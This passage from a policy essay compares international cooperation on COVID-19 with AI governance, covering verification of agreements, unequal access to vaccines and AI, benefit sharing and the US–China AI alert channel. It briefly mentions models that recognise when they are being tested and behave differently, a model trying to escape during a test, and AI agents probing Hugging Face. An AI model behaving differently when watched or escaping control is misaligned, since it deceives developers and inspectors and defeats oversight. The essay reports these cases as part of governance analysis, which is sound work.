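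| Testing for dangerous abilities | Testing a model that the developer hands over | Proving that a model has no hidden ability, or that the developer has no other model |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through several independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Using several would make cheating harder, because a state would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

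*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors need special chips less if they can enter a data centre, read its records and question its staff. This would make an early agreement possible in principle, but it depends on the kind of access that China is least willing to give. Engineers have not yet finished the devices that would protect China's secrets. Governments could get them sooner by funding the research before they agree on a treaty.

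Even perfect monitoring of computing power would leave gaps. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so a fixed limit protects less over time. Some training also resembles ordinary use, because the model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones. Tests of the finished model can also be unreliable. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves differently during a test could mislead an honest developer as well as an inspector.

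### What outsiders can detect

Once a virus has spread abroad, any competent laboratory with a sample can sequence the virus's genome, compare it with others and work out roughly how the virus has spread, whether or not the country of origin cooperates.

A few cases detected abroad can show that an outbreak is larger than officially reported. On 17 January 2020, when Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases, researchers at Imperial College London knew of three infected travellers abroad. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people, and about 3,300 passengers a day flew from it to other countries. The researchers assumed that an infection took about ten days to detect, so each infected person had roughly a 1 in 575 chance of flying abroad before detection. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 in Wuhan. The estimate was very uncertain because it relied on so few cases, but even the low end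 of its range, which ran from about 430 to 4,500, was ten times the official count.

AI incidents sometimes leave similar evidence. An organisation attacked by an AI agent may have records of the attack, and investigators used such records to show that the probing of Hugging Face had begun earlier. Journalists can also spread the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) draws on press coverage. Similarly, the WHO first heard of the outbreak in Wuhan from news reports and ProMED.

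A model that stays inside a laboratory leaves no such trace. Outsiders may see the data centre's electricity use, but not what the model can do or whether it tried to escape during a test. Staff would often be the only independent source of this information. Welsh makes a similar point about disease surveillance and recommends more protection for public health whistleblowers, although she thinks monitoring by non-state groups works best alongside a formal system. An AI agreement would need to protect whistleblowers in every country that signed it, including those where the authorities punish people for speaking out, as the police in Wuhan did.

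## Who pays and who benefits: vaccines and access to AI

Even if inspectors could verify an agreement perfectly, a government may refuse to join because it expects to pay while others benefit. Welsh ranks this distribution problem first among the causes of the failure against COVID-19. Poor countries had to report outbreaks, but rich countries got the vaccines first. With AI, poorer countries have even less of the technology, but the leading powers may need less from them.

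### Who got the vaccines

Under the COVAX plan, rich countries would buy vaccines through the scheme, and their money would help pay for doses for poor countries. According to Welsh, COVAX had distributed 617 million doses to 144 countries by early December 2021, less than half of the 1.4 billion it had aimed to deliver by the end of the year. The table shows the state of vaccination at that point.

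| Country group, end of 2021 | Share of people with a full initial course | Doses given per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70.4% | 168.7 |
| Upper-middle-income | 72.5% | 168.6 |
| Low-income | 3.99% | 11.2 |

The upper-middle-income group, which included China, did as well as the rich one. China made its own vaccines, so the gap depended both on wealth and on who could make or buy doses early.

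COVAX had little chance of competing for doses with governments that signed their own contracts with manufacturers. Some countries even drew doses from COVAX well before most developing countries had begun vaccinating. By late October 2021, donors had pledged only $18.9 billion of the $38.1 billion needed for the wider programme of tests, treatments and vaccines. Some low-income countries also struggled to administer the doses they did receive.

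### Why poorer countries wanted guarantees

Developing countries had complained about this kind of bargain long before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share its samples of H5N1 bird flu, objecting that developing countries gave away their samples and then faced high prices for the resulting vaccines. It claimed "viral sovereignty", citing the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, and other developing countries supported it. The dispute led the World Health Assembly to adopt a framework in 2011 for sharing both influenza viruses and the benefits from them. The framework covered only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19.

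A guaranteed benefit can change a government's decision to report. In the earlier example, a country lost 10 units by reporting promptly and 20 if it was caught hiding an outbreak, so hiding was the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was below 50 per cent. If reporting also earned the country vaccines worth 6 units, hiding would be better only below 20 per cent. But if the government thinks the vaccines have a one-in-three chance of arriving, the promise is worth 2 units and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. After 2021, poorer countries had good reason to discount such promises heavily.

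### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 outlines a better bargain. Under the adopted text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, states would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and, "on an equal footing", the benefits of using them. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would set aside about 10 million, at least 5 million of them free.

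The agreement leaves the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), including which manufacturers count as "participating". Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and to give companies access only after they accept binding obligations. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different conditions for different users.

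Both models include binding contracts, so the dispute is largely over how much the contracts should fix in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would link access with benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict terms at the earliest stages of research could slow it, burden small companies and push users to other data sources. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU's chief negotiator called the demand a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, answered that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

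But poorer countries may have less to bargain with than they think. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding pathogen data gives unreliable leverage, because manufacturers can often find the same pathogen elsewhere. COVID-19 supports this, since the virus's sequence was public within two weeks of the first reports from Wuhan. Pakistan's answer is that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

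Love would instead impose the obligations when a manufacturer asks to sell its product, because governments have more power over companies then. This would be easier to enforce, but many of the most valuable markets are in rich countries, so poorer countries would still depend on rich governments to make companies comply.

On 13 November 2026, member states again committed to finishing the annex for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement is therefore not in force nearly six years after the first COVID-19 vaccinations. The delay is good evidence for Welsh's ranking, because the unfinished annex determines who gives what to whom.

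### Unequal access to AI

Poorer countries start further behind in AI than they did in vaccines. Only 32 countries host the very large data centres that AI services use, according to *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026). *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that four countries had 74 per cent of the combined capacity of the supercomputers on a leading list in 2023. The list is an imperfect measure of AI capacity because it omits many private data centres.

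*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, calls the countries that control advanced chips the "Compute North" and those that must rent them the "Compute South". Renters have access only as long as the owner and its government allow it, as foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models found in June 2026.

Many people could not use a frontier model even if its developer offered it for free, because they have no internet access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites figures from 2024 showing that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries had internet access, compared with 67 per cent worldwide.

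Poorer countries may also have to follow rules they did not write. The draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier would start with a governing council of just the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal to certify countries that regulate AI properly and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A country with no frontier developer could then have to adopt other countries' rules or lose access to their AI.

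A share of the benefits would not fully answer this complaint, because a government could receive cheap AI and still resent having no vote on how to govern it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and distinguishes this from a claim to a say in how people govern it.

### Scarce doses and withheld models

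In 2021 a vaccine dose that went to one country could not go to another, and the shortage lasted until factories made enough to meet demand. AI services need chips and electricity, but serving another user costs very little compared with building the model, and copying the model's weights costs almost nothing. The owner may still restrict access for profit or security.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give an extreme example of such secrecy. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the design for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar device, and within a decade forceps were standard practice. The shortage came from the family's refusal to share, so more factories would not have ended it.

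An AI shortage of this kind could end faster than the vaccine shortage did, since a developer can open access in a day, but it could also last much longer. Safety complicates the moral case, because a government may have a sound reason to withhold a model that can break into computer networks, while forceps were of little use as a weapon.

### Offers of access in return for restraint

Several writers propose that the leading powers offer benefits to other countries in return for accepting limits on AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three things those powers could share: resources, access and profits.

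Countries can share AI resources, such as chips, data centres and training, or access to the best models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could offer money or monitored access to its most advanced models to secure international agreements that also benefit it. The earlier *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) went further, proposing that states develop advanced AI jointly under a treaty that would distribute the benefits among members.

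The form of access matters because of the commitment problem. Nobody can take back a vaccine once it has been injected, but a developer can cut off access to a model at any time. Suppose a country agrees not to build large data centres in return for ten years of access to an American model. If a new president ends that access in year three, the country loses seven years of it and has no industry of its own to fall back on.

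*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for members of an American-led partnership to use a shared model. They could reach it directly over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each country could receive a copy and run the service there. A local copy would be much harder to withdraw, which makes the promise of access more believable. It would also be riskier for the giver, because thieves would have another place to steal the weights from and the country holding the copy might break the agreement and keep the model.

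Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that offers to share AI's benefits probably wouldn't do much for equality and would likely reinforce the existing concentration of power. Vaccine donations partly support this worry, since donors often sent doses where they had strategic interests. A recipient country could reduce the danger by asking for training and equipment that it would keep if relations with the donor soured, though these would take longer to become useful.

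### Whose consent an AI agreement needs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that many benefit-sharing agreements are exchanges. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries can in effect charge for their genetic resources. Poorer countries could bargain over pathogens because outbreaks on their territory produce samples and data that others want. They have no equivalent control over frontier AI, which companies build elsewhere.

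If joining an agreement costs a poor country 10 units and its participation is worth 30 to the leading powers, any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off. Developing countries were in this position in the ozone negotiations. If a country's participation is worth only 2, the leading powers will not pay enough to cover its cost of joining. They will go ahead without it, which may be unfair but does not block the agreement.

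Downloadable models could make other countries' participation much more valuable. Once a dangerous model is on computers in a hundred countries, their governments have to find and stop the people who misuse it. The American and Chinese governments could still, without asking anyone else, prevent their own companies from publishing the next one. But many developers in poorer countries rely on free Chinese models, so those countries would lose a benefit they already have and might welcome a company that offered to publish from their territory instead.

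When a deal needs every country to join, each can hold out for a larger payment, and the deal may fail. Suppose that protection is worth 100 units to the leading powers, but only if 20 other countries all join, at a cost of 4 each. The total cost is 80, so a deal is possible. But if each country knows that it is indispensable and holds out for 6, the total rises to 120, and the deal collapses because the leading powers would pay more than the protection is worth to them.

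| Type of AI agreement | Whose participation it needs | Could poorer countries' demands block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in frontier training | The countries with leading developers and chip suppliers | Probably not, while the chips remain in a few places |
| A limit on publishing new model weights | The countries where capable developers work | Not at first, but more countries would matter as the skills spread |
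| Tracking of advanced chips | Also the countries where smugglers resell chips or companies rent them out | A few of them could |
| Control of models that people have already downloaded | Nearly every country | Yes |

The leading powers can also disagree about distribution between themselves, even if both are generous to everyone else. For example, they might disagree over a freeze that preserved the American lead in chips.

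Poorer countries that cannot block an agreement may still be unable to carry it out. A government could sign a ban on the criminal use of AI but have no investigators able to enforce it, just as a government can accept the International Health Regulations without the means to implement them. If the leading powers want the ban enforced, they will have to pay for investigators too.

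## Rivalry between the United States and China

One common explanation for the failure of international cooperation against COVID-19 is that the United States and China treated a shared threat as a contest, and no other state was strong enough to lead in their place. The same two countries dominate frontier AI, so if this explanation is right, their rivalry should harm cooperation on AI at least as much. Yet by the end of 2026 their governments had agreed to alert each other to AI incidents and, at least by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

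### How the pandemic became a contest

Relations were fairly good when the pandemic began. The two governments signed a trade deal on 15 January 2020, and nine days later President Trump publicly thanked President Xi for China's efforts and transparency. By mid-March, with the disease spreading in the United States, Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. In a phone call later that month, the two presidents promised to work together, but the accusations soon resumed.

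In May 2020 Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO, which he said China controlled. Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump ordered it again in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Also in May 2020, Xi promised $2 billion for the global response and said that a Chinese vaccine would be a global public good. By its own count, China had supplied about two billion doses abroad by the end of 2021, though it sold most of them. A Reuters investigation revealed in 2024 that the US military had run a secret social media campaign to make Filipinos distrust the Chinese vaccine.

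The two governments still dispute the origin of the virus. In April 2025 the White House published a page that blamed a laboratory leak in Wuhan, and China published a white paper suggesting the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House's account of the September summit that produced the AI alert channel, still had a link to the laboratory-leak page in the website menu above it.

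Rivalry accounts for the delay in the Security Council in 2020 and for much of the trouble over the inquiry into the virus's origin. But it does not explain why so many other countries, including American allies, restricted exports of medical goods that year. Rivalry also helped some poorer countries, because it gave China a political reason to sell them vaccines while richer states were still supplying themselves.

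The lack of leadership also resulted partly from choices made before the crisis. American and Chinese medical teams had both worked in West Africa during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an office in Beijing. In the three years before COVID-19, that office's staff fell from about 47 to about 14. The two countries had thus let an existing channel for health warnings weaken before the pandemic.

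### What the two governments have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks, while Beijing also hoped to steady the wider relationship, as earlier climate talks had.

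Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed two months later. Asia Society attributes their end mainly to how they were staffed.

Trump and Xi restarted diplomacy on AI in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing that their governments would hold talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported from a foreign ministry briefing. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific "protocol" to keep hackers and criminals away from advanced models, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. The two governments' September announcements on AI did not mention a protocol.

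After Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to another round of talks in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both within a day, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

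ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese sentences on AI, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese version uses "AI". The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation when an American official describes what Xi has accepted.

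The agreement from Shenzhen in November lacks that confirmation. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by Yang Yijun and Wang Pan (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy among the subjects on which Trump wanted more cooperation, but does not mention military decisions or the alert channel.

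| Meeting | What the leaders agreed on AI | Who has confirmed it | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Verification; all other weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks between the two governments | China's foreign ministry; Bessent also described a protocol | An agenda; the text of any protocol |
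| Washington, September 2026 | Another round of talks in November and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly the same words | What counts as an incident; who runs the channel; chip controls |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions that use AI | Bessent only | A published text; definitions; verification |

China may accept the Shenzhen understanding without having announced it. Xi's general statement is consistent with it, and Beijing has not publicly denied it. But Bessent's wording leaves its scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, then that no "major" operation should begin without a human. If an officer approved an attack in the morning and 500 drones spent the afternoon choosing their own targets, that would break the first version of the rule but arguably not the second.

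Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By early December, no further step was publicly known, and it was unclear whether the round of talks promised for November had taken place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account does not describe a separate session on AI.

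### How the alert channel might work

Neither government has said publicly which office will run the channel. So far, economic officials have handled the negotiations. Stanciuc reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed the channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

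These consultations had already reached their eighth round, so the officials know each other and meet often. But trade negotiators would not normally be the first to learn of a cyberattack. The arrangement could also tie AI talks to trade disputes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

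The threshold for an alert is also uncertain. The original American proposal covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The September announcements refer only to AI incidents, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that each country would report on its own models.

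The Hugging Face intrusion in July is a useful test of these definitions. An American company's agents attacked another company based in the United States, so the US government might have treated it as a domestic matter. But Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, and nobody knew at first how far the agents had gone. The Chinese government would have wanted to be told early, while American officials might have preferred to wait until they knew more.

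Unlike the International Health Regulations, the AI announcements set no deadline for reporting an incident and give no third party the right to ask about one. They also do not require companies to tell their own governments about an incident, so a government may have no warning to pass on.

An alert could prevent a conflict if a government would otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that deep mistrust makes this mistake likely when AI is involved in a cyber incident. But the receiving government has to decide whether to believe the alert. Suppose an AI system based in China disrupts American hospitals, and Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that Beijing would send an alert after 90 per cent of accidents, but would falsely claim an accident after half of its deliberate attacks. An alert should then lower Washington's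 estimate from 60 to about 45 per cent. If Beijing would lie after 90 per cent of attacks, the alert should not change the estimate.

Having a channel also makes silence more alarming. With the original numbers, Washington should raise its estimate to about 88 per cent if no alert comes. That would be a dangerous conclusion if Beijing was silent only because a Chinese company had not told it about the accident. An alert would be more convincing if it came before the other side noticed the harm, or if it included technical records that are hard to fake.

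Officials must also answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, therefore recommends regular meetings on a narrow subject, so that officials have a working channel before a crisis. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. But China cancelled those meetings too, in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

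Starting small may be more realistic than agreeing on a complete set of rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, proposes "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually add more. This would give them practice, but discussing news reports would not test whether either government would reveal something damaging. It also would not answer Yang's objection that a hotline between two governments misses incidents that others notice first.

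### Competition alongside the talks

The United States issued its new controls on the remote use of AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while officials were preparing to discuss shared risks. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

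China has narrowed the gap in models much faster. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. These scores don't cover models that developers in either country have not released. Still, an American government that sees its lead shrinking has more reason to guard its chips and to doubt that it can slow down without losing that lead.

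The administration says it wants to keep this lead. Trump gave this in September as the reason for his reluctance to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

Chinese officials describe American restrictions as the problem. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Ambassador Xie Feng warned Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called for shared "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race. In mid-November the foreign ministry rejected political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Both governments' arguments serve their interests. The United States is ahead in chips and presents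 its lead as a safety measure, while China needs chips and presents access to them as cooperation.

These accusations have not yet stopped the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. But Trump had also thanked Xi in January 2020, and that goodwill lasted only until the virus caused serious harm in the United States. The AI understandings have not faced a comparable test. They also depend heavily on the two leaders, and the Geneva talks ended when one of the governments changed.

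### The UN and the AI summits

In 2024 the two countries still supported each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI at the United Nations. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills.

Their approaches have since diverged. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. In February 2026 the US science adviser told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. Other countries have sometimes refused too.

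| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit declaration, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi AI summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |

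The UN panel is meant to summarise evidence, not make rules, so the United States cannot have voted against it only to protect American companies from restrictions. It also objected to giving the UN a role. The New Delhi declaration was easier for both the United States and China to accept because it relied on voluntary initiatives and created no UN authority.

At A Coruña, about 35 countries endorsed a non-binding text that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, but the United States and China refused. Nine months later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi privately accepted a similar but far less detailed principle in the Shenzhen understanding. They may have preferred to settle the matter with their main rival, and may also have wanted a promise so general that nobody could easily accuse them of breaking it.

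Leadership has failed differently in AI than it did in global health in 2020, when the United States gave up much of its role. Both the United States and China are willing to lead on AI, but only in settings that suit them. China favours institutions where it can win over developing countries, while the Trump administration favours direct deals and American technology. Other governments can join Chinese initiatives or buy American products, but neither lets them make the two powers restrain themselves.

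### Shared danger or agreement without sacrifice

The more hopeful reading of this record is that rivals will cooperate on AI sooner than they did on COVID-19 because AI's dangers are shared and partly military. An AI system that started a war by mistake could destroy both countries. Small groups might also use AI to make biological weapons, and a rival's weakness would not protect either government from them. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" but thinks the two countries could work together on narrow subjects where they clearly share a risk.

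The timing also gives some support to this view. In 2020 the two governments quarrelled during a pandemic, whereas they agreed on an AI alert channel before any AI catastrophe had occurred. But they had also cooperated on infectious disease before 2020, so it would be fairer to compare the new channel with the CDC's Beijing office than with the quarrels that followed the outbreak.

The other reading is that the two countries have agreed only to measures that take no advantage away from either. Neither wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The alert channel does not affect chip controls, and nobody has published a rule that would stop either army from using a weapon it wants. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented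 summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for talks on nuclear risks, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The similarity suggests that the AI promises may owe as much to the leaders' wish for a successful summit as to the danger of AI.

An agreement can be useful even if neither side makes concessions. Brookings argues that the two governments should begin by exchanging information about risks, without making it part of a bargain, and should discuss limits only once they have built some trust. Export controls would remain a separate subject. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. By this reasoning, the absence of concessions in 2026 is reasonable as a first stage but becomes a problem if the talks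 never get beyond it.

The second reading fits the evidence better so far. A shared fear of accidents may explain why the governments chose these subjects, but they could agree while still competing over chips because agreeing required them to give up little. There is no evidence that either would give up a military or commercial advantage to make AI safer. Concern that the other side would gain more would make such a concession even harder.

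Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Another general statement or a promise of more talks would fit both readings. It would be more revealing if one government warned the other about an embarrassing accident before the press discovered it. If each kept learning of the other's accidents from the news, the channel would be accomplishing little.

A written military rule would also be evidence of willingness to cooperate if it restricted a weapon that one side was ahead in. An exchange of concessions would be too, such as more American chips in return for inspections of how Chinese companies use them, or a joint delay in releasing models that failed agreed safety tests. The hardest test of the channel for AI alerts might be a crisis over Taiwan. If officials kept answering each other's alerts while other talks were suspended, that would be strong evidence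 that both governments valued protection from a shared danger more than the chance to punish a rival.
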